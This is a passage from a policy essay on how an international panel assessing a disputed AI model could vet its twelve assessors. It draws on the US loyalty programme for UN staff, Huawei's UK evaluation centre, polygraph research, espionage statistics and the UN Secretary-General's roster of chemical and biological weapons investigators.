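If A and B learn too little about the three readers from a certificate, somebody has to investigate the readers in a way both governments would believe. A reader's home state has the police and intelligence files, but at least one rival may distrust that state. The international body is easier to trust but has no such files. The fullest trial of home-state vetting outside an alliance was the US government's programme of investigating the loyalty of its own citizens at the UN and other international organisations, which ran from 1953 until a court stopped it in 1986.

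### The American loyalty programme

Secretary-General Trygve Lie asked for clearances of American UN staff as early as 1949, over objections from Russia, Canada and staff groups, according to the US National Archives' *Classification 138*. Allegations of Communist infiltration at the UN followed. A commission of jurists advised Lie not to employ any American he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States, and advised the US government to give him the information he needed to decide. President Truman signed Executive Order 10422 on 9 January 1953, and the clearance programme came to cover more than 3,000 Americans.

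The original text of *Executive Order 10422*, from the Truman Library, required the FBI to conduct a full field investigation of every American on the UN's internationally recruited staff. In these investigations, agents question people who know the candidate. An amendment that June created the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board, made up of at least three US government officials.

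The current text of the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953) includes later amendments that made the checks lighter. For non-professional posts of up to six months, officials search only the State Department's files. For everyone else, they search the files of the FBI, the federal personnel office and other agencies. If they find anything "derogatory", the FBI does a full field investigation, and any case that still looks bad goes to the Board. The candidate can then answer a written statement of the allegations, bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, as far as secrecy permits.

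The Board asked whether there was "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government. Unlike in a criminal trial, such a doubt counted against the candidate. The Board could consider espionage, sabotage, advocacy of revolution and, in 1953, "sympathetic association" with a group that the Attorney General had designated as subversive. The Secretary of State forwarded the Board's opinion as advice to the Secretary-General, who made the final decision.

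The Secretary-General learned little from the Board's advice. Franklin's *Memorandum for the Files* records a meeting in August 1953 between the Board and State Department officials. If favourable evidence had overcome an allegation, the Board would report the clearance and leave the allegation out. If it found against someone, it would send a summary of the allegations but remove the names of any federal employees among that person's associates. The Secretary-General would therefore have trouble checking those allegations.

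The programme found very few people with links to Communist groups. By 1975 the FBI thought the main subversive problem at the UN was Russian nationals, not the Americans whom the programme investigated, but the order did not cover Russians.

The number of dismissals understates the programme's effect. According to congressional testimony, only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds by 1963, but in "many instances" organisations had decided not to select an applicant. At the 1953 meeting, a State Department official had predicted that if an early search turned up something derogatory, the Secretary-General might choose another applicant and the investigation might end there. Someone rejected in this way would never reach the hearing and might never learn why they were rejected.

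### Resistance from organisations, tribunals and courts

The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) refused to let FBI agents interview their employees or read their files. This protected their independence, but investigators could not question the people who saw the candidate at work every day.

Eleven Americans at the UN lost their jobs after declining to answer a Senate committee's questions about Communist Party membership and subversive activity. The UN's administrative tribunal ruled for them and awarded them a total of $179,420. The International Court of Justice held in 1954 that the General Assembly had to honor such awards when it set the UN's budget, according to the case note *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*.

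Peter Duberg, an American at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, ignored two US government questionnaires and declined to appear before the Loyalty Board. In August 1954 UNESCO's Director-General told him that this conduct fell short of the integrity the job required and that his contract would end in December. Duberg and three colleagues in the same position won before the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which heard UNESCO staff cases. UNESCO challenged the tribunal's authority, but the International Court of Justice upheld it by 10 votes to 3 in *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956), so the four judgments stood. The Court did not decide whether an international official may refuse a loyalty check by their own government. An AI panel could avoid this dispute by writing consent to vetting into staff contracts before anyone starts work.

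American courts eventually did more damage to the programme than the tribunals. David Ozonoff, a doctor and health planner, had been cleared by a full FBI investigation, which took several months, before a six-month WHO appointment. When he applied again, the government told him he needed a new clearance. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit held that the order was unlawful as applied to WHO applicants because its wording on "advocacy" was so broad that it might deter them from legal political speech. The court also noted that WHO apparently had no such arrangement with any other country.

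A government can block someone without refusing a clearance, as William Hinton's case shows. Hinton, a Pennsylvania farmer who had written several books on China, worked on a UN grasslands project in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, and the US government cleared him each time. In 1983 the clearance did not come. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told him it could not complete his appointment without the American report, so he returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government. He received his clearance in April 1984, after suing and waiting about 20 months. He blamed the delay on his political writing, but the government disputed this.

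In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), Judge Troutman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order. He objected that it never defined "loyalty" or "derogatory information", and that officials could pass allegations to an employer before the candidate could answer them. He also criticised the government for applying the order to every job, whatever the duties.

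One of the government's arguments was that an international organisation might put an American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that this person fairly represented American interests. Troutman took this as a sign that the government was judging people's politics. But A's government would probably think the same way about its three seats on the twelve-person panel. It would want people who shared its view of the matter, and the more carefully it chose them for that, the less their agreement with a finding would mean to B.

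The order's current status is unclear. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* reports that Troutman's injunction barred the government from advising any organisation on the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen". Yet the eCFR's *Title 5*, the online edition of the federal personnel regulations, still listed a chapter for the Loyalty Board in June 2026, though this does not prove that the Board still meets. The National Archives describes the checks on American UN staff in the present tense, but the text is undated.

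A narrower American programme for AI assessors might survive in court. Neither judgment held that the President lacks power in this area, and the First Circuit stressed that Ozonoff's work was medical and that the government had identified no tangible harm. The government would have a much stronger case for investigating someone who reads working attack methods, especially if it asked about foreign intelligence services and not about political opinions.

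### What an international body could check alone

Six of the nine kinds of source listed in Truman's order were government files, including those of the FBI, military intelligence and the local police. The other three were schools, former employers and references, which an international body could consult without any government's help.

The international body could also learn a lot about AI specialists from their public work. Papers name co-authors, employers and sometimes funders, and an interviewer could ask about a three-year gap in an otherwise steady record. With the candidate's consent, the body could read bank statements and tax returns, and ask for a list of shares, grants, consulting contracts and job offers. It would probably be better than a home state at finding conflicts of interest, because most vetting offices look for disloyalty and may not care that a candidate owns shares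 in a competitor of the developer under assessment.

The body could also ask about ties to the candidate's own government, which a home state has no reason to treat as a problem. It should ask whether the candidate is on leave from a government job, has a duty to report back, or receives a second salary.

But everything in such a file comes from the candidate, from people the candidate has met, or from the public record. A candidate who hides a bank account will not consent to a search of it. The body cannot compel a bank or a former colleague to answer, and it has no informants inside intelligence services. If a candidate lies, the body can withdraw the job but cannot prosecute. A well-prepared false identity, such as the GRU officer's Brazilian one, would probably pass.

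Existing organisations vet their staff less than they could. The IAEA does not formally vet its inspectors, as Kelley reported, although it advises states to screen workers at nuclear sites for trustworthiness. The checks it suggests cover criminal records, references, work history, finances and medical records. An AI body could carry out most of these checks with a candidate's consent. Criminal records are the main exception, since even a police certificate supplied by the applicant has to come from a government.

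### Huawei's evaluation centre

In November 2010, the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in its telecommunications equipment before British networks relied on it. Huawei employed and paid the staff, but the British government vetted them.

A parliamentary committee objected to this arrangement in 2013 and recommended that the staff work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed it. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) accepts that the arrangement appeared to create conflicts of interest but concludes that it was the best way to keep full access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would have complicated access for outsiders.

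Darroch proposed more British control instead. GCHQ could already veto appointments through vetting, and he recommended that it also chair the panel that chose senior staff. GCHQ would chair a new Oversight Board, with a deputy chair from Huawei. Vetted auditors would check each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), all staff, 39 of them at the end of 2020, had to pass Developed Vetting as a general rule. Vetting typically took six months, and recruits worked under escort until it was complete. Nobody failed that year. Delays had been a problem from the start, since the auditors had already raised the need for prompt clearance in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *HCSEC Report* on its first year of work.

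The staff reported problems with Huawei's work even though the company paid them. The board's 2019 report, based on their work, found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The report did not attribute these defects to interference by the Chinese state. The 2021 report found no overall improvement, and the board, whose deputy chair was a Huawei executive, approved it unanimously. This is good evidence that paid evaluators can criticise their employer, though it cannot show that they reported every flaw they found.

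The company still had some influence through its contracts. According to the same 2021 report, a contractual matter had in practice limited British officials' freedom to choose which products the centre examined. An international panel could be limited in the same way if its test computers belonged to A's developer.

The arrangement worked partly because Britain could search the staff's records. Developed Vetting has a ten-year residence rule, so most of them probably had extensive files in Britain. B would not have comparable files on A's nationals. Huawei also had a reason to cooperate, since it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and only the British government had to believe the results.

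### Five ways to divide the checking

An international body could rely on home states to vet staff, do all the vetting itself, or combine the two. The times in the table are rough estimates for one candidate. They are based on Huawei's centre, where vetting typically took six months, and on the American programme, which took several months for Ozonoff and about 20 months for Hinton.

| Design | What it catches | What it misses | Time | What a rival service could learn |
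|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home state only | Crimes, debts and lies about life at home | Agents whom the home state itself sent | 3 to 20 months | Little, unless the home state's files leak |
| International body only | False career claims and conflicts of interest | Well-documented false identities, secret recruitment | 1 to 2 months | The whole file, if it has an agent in the security office |
| Home state plus objections from others | Also spies whom another state has already identified | Spies whom no objecting state knows about | 1 to 2 months more than the home state | Each candidate's name and career |
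| Rivals check each other's nominees | Ties to the intelligence service of the nominee's own state | Anything in records the rival cannot reach | At least 6 months, with no natural end | Debts, family and health, from the nominee's own answers |
| Joint board | Contradictions between several states' answers and the body's file | Whatever every state misses or withholds | 6 to 12 months | The answers that the board discusses |

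The case of the false Brazilian is the best argument for letting other states object. The Dutch service exposed him, although he was not Dutch and did not claim to be. Similarly, A's counter-intelligence officers may know things about a candidate from a third state that the candidate's own government does not. Objections are hard to handle, however, because B may expose an informant if it gives its reasons. If it can object without giving any, it can remove an honest expert whose opinions it dislikes. The Loyalty Board had a similar problem inside a single government, and its rules let it withhold reasons on security grounds.

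If A and B vetted each other's nominees, each would get the assurance it most wants. B's investigators would look for the ties that A would conceal. But a completed vetting form would also help B's intelligence service choose whom to approach and how, much as UN personnel files could help the KGB. A would probably forbid any nominee who had ever held an A clearance to fill in B's form.

B could do a smaller check using only a name, a photograph, a date of birth and a list of past jobs. It would compare these with its own files and answer yes or no. This would expose much less information but also find much less, and in practice it would be an objection procedure.

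A joint board could keep most of the file away from both rivals, A and B. The candidate would give the full form only to the international body's security office. The home state and both rivals would each receive the short list of identifying details and answer the same written questions, such as whether they knew of any contact between the candidate and an intelligence service. The board would compare the answers with the body's own file, interview the candidate and hear their response to any allegation before deciding.

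The board's decision would still depend on honest answers. B could approve its own agent, or invent a contact to remove a candidate it disliked. A false accusation is easier to test before a joint board than in a private letter to the director, because A, the home state and the candidate can all contest it. A false approval is much harder to detect. If A and B could each veto any decision, the board might never clear anybody.

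### Vetting the twelve

Under the access plan, only the three readers from other states would see the raw outputs. Vetting by a joint board is slow and intrusive, so the panel should reserve it for those three and use a quicker, less intrusive check for the other nine.

Nationals of states A and B could each get a certificate from their home state, and the international body could then check them for shares, job offers and false career claims. A longer investigation probably wouldn't change A's assumption that B's three nationals will report to their government. The three outsiders who see only scores need only the international body's check.

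Delay is a strong reason to keep the joint board's list short. Suppose each candidate has a 90% chance of clearing within six months, independently of the others. If all twelve had to pass, the chance of a complete panel on time would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. For three named readers it would be 0.9³, or about 73%. If the board examined all six outsiders and used any three who passed, the chance would be above 99%, but investigators would have to look into the private lives of three more people.

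The panel's readers could study the scores and the test design while the board decided on their access to the raw outputs, just as Huawei's recruits worked under escort during their vetting.

Hinton's 20-month wait is a reason to set a deadline for the home state. If the state has not answered within six months, the international body should treat the lack of an answer as missing information. It could then appoint the candidate to work that does not involve the raw outputs, and offer the job of reading them to someone else. The home state could still keep a critic from seeing the most hazardous evidence by not answering, but it could not keep that person off the panel.

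The people who run the security office would need vetting at least as strict as the readers', because they would hold six complete files. A single corrupt officer could copy the files for B or clear B's agent, much as Herman Simm could have done in Estonia. The office could reduce the damage by destroying bank statements and medical details once the board had decided, and keeping only the decision and its reasons.

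## What vetting can and cannot predict

Even if every government answered a joint board's questions honestly, the board would know only how the three readers had behaved so far, and would have to predict what they would do after learning a working attack method. Very few people with clearances become spies, and many of those who do may not decide to until years after being cleared. Vetting offices also have no good way to learn whether their refusals were right, because the candidates they refuse don't get access to the secrets they might have betrayed.

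### Screening 500 candidates

Suppose 500 people apply to become assessors and 5 of them are disloyal, a base rate of 1%. A screen, which might combine interviews and record checks, catches 80% of the disloyal candidates and wrongly flags 10% of the loyal ones.

| | Disloyal | Loyal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | About 50 | About 54 |
| Passed | 1 | About 445 | About 446 |
| All candidates | 5 | 495 | 500 |

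If the organisers chose twelve people at random from the original 500, the chance of including at least one disloyal person would be about 11%. If they rejected everyone the screen flagged and chose from the rest, the chance would fall to 12 in 446, or about 2.7%. The screen therefore removes about three-quarters of the risk, but more than 90% of the people it flags are loyal, about 12 for each disloyal one.

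An organisation that needs only twelve people might accept this if plenty of the remaining 446 can do the work. The loss matters more in a small pool. With 60 candidates and the same base rate, the screen would wrongly flag about six people. There is a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) that the pool contains nobody disloyal, in which case everyone the screen flags is loyal.

The 80% and 10% are assumptions. Nobody has measured these rates for a full security investigation, but researchers have tried to measure them for one of its tools, the polygraph.

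### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed how well polygraphs work, especially for screening employees. It based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested whether polygraphs could detect lies about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. Only four simulated employee screening.

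The committee concluded that the polygraph can distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident well above chance, though far from perfectly, when subjects have not been trained to beat it. Screening is harder because the questions are vaguer. People know whether they took a file home yesterday, but they may be unsure whether something they once did counts as revealing classified information.

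To illustrate the problem, the committee imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than it thought a real polygraph could be, with an accuracy index of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
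| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

On the first setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who does. The second setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A high percentage of correct results means little when spies are rare, since an office that passed everyone would classify 99.9% of employees correctly.

The base rate, meaning the share of people tested who are lying, affects the results more than the quality of the test does. The National Research Council considered a lie-detection test with an accuracy index of 0.80 that catches half of all liars. If half of the people taking it are lying, as might be true of suspects in a criminal case, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being a liar. If only one in 1,000 is lying, the chance falls to 0.4%.

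The screen assumed for the 500 candidates was more accurate than the committee's hypothetical test. On its stricter setting, the committee's test also catches 80% of spies, but it wrongly flags 16% of loyal people. It would flag about 79 loyal people among the 500 candidates, instead of 50.

The committee still thought that polygraph tests could deter some misconduct and lead some people to confess. It advised that if agencies use the tests at all, they should investigate in detail when someone fails, and no one should lose a job because of a failed test alone. It also worried that officials who trusted the polygraph too much might relax their other precautions. An international panel could make the same mistake with any screening test, for example by showing the raw outputs to more people because everyone had passed.

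### Why vetting offices cannot check their own accuracy

A vetting office cannot calculate how often it is right, because it does not know how the people it refused would have behaved. A spy and an honest person refused because of debt look the same in its records, since neither went on to betray anything. Among the people it accepted, it knows only about the spies who have been caught. Combining several methods may well work better than using one, but the National Research Council found no serious studies of such combinations.

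One partial test of vetting would be to follow people who received access against the vetting office's advice. Such appointments were politically disputed in Britain in 2026, and in April the government was asked in Parliament how many people it had appointed to vetted roles in the previous five years against the recommendation of United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), which carries out the checks. Jarvis (2026), the responsible minister, replied in *Public Appointments* that UKSV provides a service and that each department is accountable for its appointments and for managing the risks. The Prime Minister had just ordered a review of the vetting system and of the case of Peter Mandelson, a former ambassador to Washington. Sir Adrian Fulford chairs the review, according to the *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026).

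The closest thing to a follow-up of rejected candidates would be a record of how people behaved after departments appointed them against the vetters' advice. They would still be a poor sample, because departments probably overrule the vetters mainly for people they already know and badly want. An international body could collect better data by recording every concern its investigators raise, including concerns about people it hires anyway. A body with twelve assessors would need decades to learn much from its own records, but several organisations could pool theirs.

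### When Americans became spies, and why

Most of the systematic evidence about spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US defence department created in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for some 20 years. PERSEREC has published four reviews of Americans who spied. The first covered 117 people, and the latest, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), covers 209. Researchers coded each person's job, motives and circumstances, mainly from press reports, court papers and books.

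Herbig classifies 186 of the 209 as having committed classic espionage, which usually means passing government secrets to a foreign power. When they began, 134 (72%) held a security clearance. Another 10 used what they had learned under an old clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice's access. American investigators had therefore approved most of these spies at some point.

Some spies were already working with a foreign intelligence service when investigators approved them. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers, an American academic, and then told him to find a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst with a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for 30 years. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading official on Cuba, trained in Cuba before she began her career in American intelligence. Her training included practice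 polygraph tests. The National Research Council worried about this sort of preparation because its estimates of polygraph accuracy apply to people who have had none.

Investigators can sometimes catch a foreign intelligence service's recruit before he gains access to secrets. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, a total of $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and the CIA. He failed the State Department's examination twice. The CIA invited him for interviews in 2010, and the authorities arrested him weeks later for lying about his foreign contacts, before he had seen any classified documents. Herbig thinks the CIA had probably recognized his deception well before the interviews.

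Other spies turn only after they have the job, as Shevchenko did at the UN. Herbig does not count them, but the spies' ages suggest there are many. Of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, 34 were at least 40 years old. 59% of the 67 volunteered, so a security office that watched only for approaches by foreign agents would have missed them. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the other 27, and foreign intelligence services recruited 16.

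A recruit may also be mistaken about who receives the secrets. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, sold information to a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo, believing it was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. If an investigator had asked Bergersen whether he was helping China, he could have sincerely denied it. State B could use the same trick on one of the panel's outsiders by approaching them through a consultant from a friendly country.

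The main motives have also changed over time:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Grievance, usually about work | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Wish to please someone | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |

Checking for debts would have worked better for the spies of the 1980s than for later ones, who were nearly as likely to act mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause as for money. But the coders had to infer motives from published accounts, and spies often make excuses after their arrest. Many spies also had more than one motive. Grievance was the main motive for 10 people in the latest group but played some part for 20 of them.

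All of these people were Americans acting against the United States, which limits what an AI panel can learn from them. If one of B's nationals tells B's intelligence service what the panel has read, that person is serving their country and may have no debts, grudges or marital problems. PERSEREC's research is a better guide to the six outsiders, and to any of A's nationals who might sell A's secrets.

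### Debt, divorce and grievance

Herbig also looked for personal crises in the six months before each person began spying. Of the 209 people, 68 (33%) had reported trouble with debt, 20 had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair and 19 had separated or divorced. An immediate financial crisis seems to have set off the spying in 16 cases, and a conflict at work or with another person in 16 others. Published accounts leave out a lot about people's private lives, so the true numbers may be higher.

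Without a comparison group of loyal employees, nobody can tell how well these signs predict spying. Suppose that 10% of loyal employees also have trouble with debt. In the National Research Council's example of 10,000 employees, about 3 of the 10 spies and about 1,000 of the others would have debt trouble. Learning that an employee had debt trouble would raise the chance that they were a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 300. An employer that dismissed everyone with debt trouble would lose about a tenth of its staff and keep about 7 of the 10 spies.

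Some crises also begin only after a person has the job, so vetting beforehand cannot detect them. Ariel Weinmann joined the US Navy in 2003 and came to resent life on his submarine. He missed the celebration when the submarine returned to port because he was ordered to stand guard, and then his fiancée left him. In July 2005 he deserted with a stolen laptop full of classified files, and he later gave the Russian embassy in Vienna a manual for the submarine's missile system.

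In a 2006 study that Herbig summarises, Band and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared spies with employees who had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. In most cases in both groups, stressful events, including punishment by the employer, made the act more likely. Colleagues could often have noticed worrying behaviour beforehand, and in many cases the organisation missed or ignored broken rules. The researchers also found that people with certain personal traits reacted much worse to stress, so an event that barely troubled one employee might push another towards a crime.

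These findings are more useful for looking after staff than for choosing them. A panel could offer confidential help with debts and let an assessor take a break from hazardous evidence during a divorce. It should also avoid causing grievances itself. An honest assessor who loses six months' work because of a mistaken security report would have good reason to be angry, and would still remember the evidence.

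### Continuous vetting

The United States used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years, but it has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers repeatedly check records about employees and alert officials to possible problems. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), on the government's vetting reforms, says that the main investigating agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. *Federal Workforce*, a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, says that the council had already reported that all national security personnel were enrolled in continuous vetting.

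Even so, the Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", because delays in improving continuous vetting were limiting its effectiveness. The agency's pending cases rose from about 101,000 to about 121,000 in one quarter, partly because investigators still have to follow up the alerts.

There is not yet a public measure of how many disloyal people continuous vetting catches under these reforms. Auditors surveyed 45 departments and agencies and 626 contractors. Most of the agencies reported that continuous vetting had reduced risk, saved money or brought other benefits, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*. This is encouraging, but the agencies were assessing their own system.

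Officials have much better figures on speed, though these don't measure whether investigators approved the right people. GAO found that initial Top Secret clearances took longer and longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. According to the council's report, the average time for the fastest 90% of what it calls high-risk investigations fell from 157 days to 67 within three quarters.

Britain has struggled to keep its follow-up checks on schedule. People with Developed Vetting are due a full renewal after seven years, with interim checks for changes in their circumstances. UKSV aimed to finish 85% of these interim checks within 95 days, but the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* found in January 2023 that UKSV had missed this target since the start of 2018. UKSV had 877 employees and needed an estimated 1,145. The government later dropped an expensive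 plan to transform the service and chose gradual improvements, which its security board approved in September 2024, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme*.

Even prompt checks can miss a relationship that leaves no official record. Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US military's Pacific Command, began an affair with a Chinese student he had met at a conference. He was required to report foreign contacts, but he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He gave her classified information, including details of nuclear war plans. An automated search of court and bank records would probably have found nothing. A colleague who knew about the affair might have reported it, although people are generally reluctant to inform on coworkers.

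An international panel could not copy the American system, because that would require a constant supply of police and financial records from every assessor's country, including B. But the panel has only twelve assessors, so a security officer could talk to each of them every month, review their contact reports and ask for new bank statements.

The panel would also have to expect false alarms. If each assessor had a 10% chance of causing one in a given year, a panel of twelve would have about a 72% chance of at least one. Suspending one of B's nationals over a false alarm could wreck B's confidence in the finding. The panel could instead let the person keep their seat but pause their access to sensitive files while it investigated.

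### Leaks to the press

A screen for spies will not necessarily find people who might talk to a journalist. Seven of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group leaked information to the press or other unauthorized people, and she also discusses Edward Snowden, who fled before he could stand trial. Her earlier groups contain no leakers, which is weak evidence that leaking has become more common, because American prosecutors brought few such cases before 2009 and at least a dozen after that. The increase may mostly reflect their decisions.

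The National Research Council thought that unauthorised disclosure, including careless talk between lovers, was probably far more common than espionage. The signs also differ, because a spy may have a secret foreign contact or unexplained money, as 44 of the 209 people in Herbig's study did, while a leaker may have neither. Snowden and Chelsea Manning both held high-level clearances when they gave large collections of secret documents to publishers. Herbig describes John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, as someone who enjoyed helping journalists as an expert and went too far by sharing the names of CIA officers.

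Suppose that 5% of candidates would speak to a journalist if they thought the panel was hiding something, and that the screen flags them no more often than anyone else. A panel of twelve would then have a 46% chance of including at least one such person, no matter how well the screen detected spies. The access plan reduces the danger, because only three of the twelve would have an attack method to disclose. The other nine could still reveal how the panel was voting or what it had been told about the model.

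A leak to the press usually becomes known at once, so the panel can warn the owners of vulnerable networks, but espionage may stay hidden for years. In Herbig's latest group, 12 of the 67 spied for at least five years. A secret leak to B may therefore be worse for A than a newspaper story, unless the newspaper prints the method.

### Candidates with foreign ties

A panel needs people who speak B's language, know its laboratories and have worked with its scientists. National vetting offices tend to treat this experience as a risk, and PERSEREC's figures appear to support them. Among the 67 people in the latest group, 31 (46%) had foreign relatives and 39 (58%) had foreign business, professional or social connections.

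But these figures leave out the loyal people with foreign relatives, who may number in the hundreds of thousands. Investigators may also find more spies among immigrants because they look harder at them. Prosecutions of unregistered foreign agents grew partly because American forces captured intelligence files in Iraq, which naturally named people with Iraqi connections. Of the 30 people in the latest group who were at least partly loyal to another country or cause, 13 were born in the United States.

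Foreign connections would hardly help investigators identify disloyal members of an international panel. A sign is useful only if it is more common among disloyal people than loyal ones, and almost every AI researcher with an international career has foreign colleagues, co-authors or friends.

The polygraph may add its own bias. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may react to the test in ways that look like lying if they belong to a stigmatised group or believe the examiner already thinks they are guilty. A national of B facing an examiner from A could easily fit both descriptions.

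A screen's average error rate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose 100 of the 495 loyal candidates have close ties to A or B, and the screen wrongly flags 30% of them but only 5% of the others. It would flag 30 people with close ties and about 20 without, roughly the same total of 50 as before. The overall error rate would still be 10%, but a loyal candidate with close ties would be six times as likely as one without them to lose the job unfairly.

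People with ties to both rivals, A and B, could be rejected most often. If A's officials reject 30% of loyal candidates with ties to B, B's officials reject 30% of those with ties to A, and their decisions are independent, 49% of loyal candidates with ties to both would pass both vettings. These may be the people best able to explain each side's evidence to the other.

Neither Herbig nor the National Research Council measured how often vetting offices wrongly refuse people with foreign ties, so the 30% is only an illustration. The panel could measure part of the problem by comparing how often its screen flags candidates with and without such ties. The panel should also ask what each tie could make the candidate do. A cousin in B whom the candidate sees at weddings is much less worrying than a laboratory in B that pays half the candidate's salary. Candidates should be able to answer these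 concerns before anyone rejects their application.

### When a rival chooses the candidates

The 1% base rate might be reasonable for people who apply on their own initiative, but B's government would choose its nominees. If a quarter of them worked for its intelligence service, three nominees would have a 58% chance of including at least one such person, as in the earlier example. The figure of a quarter comes from the American estimate about Soviet staff at the UN. B's own vetting would not remove these people, because B would have sent them deliberately.

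Suppose the international body applied the earlier screen to 100 nominees from B, 25 of them intelligence officers. If the screen still caught 80% of the officers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would flag 20 officers and about 8 innocent people. More than 70% of flags would now be correct, because the base rate is much higher. But 5 officers would remain among the roughly 73 nominees who passed, and a team of three drawn at random from them would have about a 19% chance of including at least one officer.

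The screen would probably do much worse than that, because B controls the records and could coach its officers for the interviews. If the screen caught only 20% of the officers, the chance that at least one of the three was an officer would be about 54%, only slightly lower than with no screen.

A could not learn much from seeing B's three nominees pass, either. With this weaker screen, all three have about a 67% chance of passing if a quarter of B's nominees are intelligence officers, and about a 73% chance if none are.

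## Drawing assessors from state-nominated rosters

Vetting is slow as well as unreliable. Huawei's centre typically needed six months to vet a recruit, but a dispute about an AI model may have to be settled within weeks. If A's developer plans to release its model next month, a finding in six months will come too late, and the developer may have a stronger model by then. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, models went from first breaking into a weakly defended network to defeating the hardest one in about eight months.

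International organisations deal with a similar problem by keeping a roster, a standing list of experts they can quickly form a team from. States usually nominate the experts. An AI body could also keep a state-nominated roster and vet the people on it before any dispute began.

### The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism

The Secretary-General's Mechanism is the UN's procedure for investigating the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly created it in 1987. It has no standing team of inspectors, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps its state-nominated roster. The OPCW now handles chemical cases unless they involve a country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Mechanism is still the only international means of investigating the alleged use of biological weapons, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged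 Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

The rules are in the UN's *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989). An investigation would go like this:

1. **States nominate people.** They can propose qualified experts, who do the fieldwork, and expert consultants, who advise the Secretary-General. They can also offer laboratories.
2. **The UN prepares them.** UNODA runs training courses, and the Secretary-General is supposed to identify core teams with the right mix of skills before anything happens.
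3. **A state reports an attack.** The Secretary-General should decide whether to investigate within 24 hours, if possible.
4. **The Secretary-General chooses a team.** The consultants can recommend experts. The Secretary-General appoints them directly, notifies them in the way agreed with the state that nominated them, and names a team leader.
5. **The team leaves.** It should be on its way within 48 hours of the decision, if possible, and so within three days of the original report.
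6. **The team reports.** Any expert may add a personal view to the final report.

Six experts with careers in governments or armed forces, including a Soviet lieutenant-general and an American arms control official, drafted these rules. The rules let the Secretary-General evaluate a nominee's abilities and expertise but do not provide for investigating the person's debts, contacts or loyalties. This may be reasonable for work that ends in a published report, since the experts have to keep their information secret only until then. But an assessor of AI evidence would have to keep an attack method secret long after the panel announced its finding.

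### Who is on the roster

In July 2026 the roster had 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), UNODA's newsletter for people on the roster. The newsletter's January 2026 issue reported 660 qualified experts as of December 2025, from at least 59 of the UN's 193 member states. UNODA considers Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean underrepresented on the roster.

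Most people on the roster have probably had little recent training. UNODA has run seven basic courses since 2022, and the latest, in Johannesburg in July 2026, had 16 participants from 11 countries. If all seven were that size, they trained about 112 people, or 17% of the present roster. Some of the others took courses before 2022, but UNODA didn't hold its first refresher course until October 2025. That course was for a small group, which included people who had trained more than five years earlier.

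UNODA also contacts the whole roster once a year to see who responds and who is available. In April 2026 it asked everyone to update their profiles, and it scheduled a first simulation exercise in Italy for the week of 30 November.

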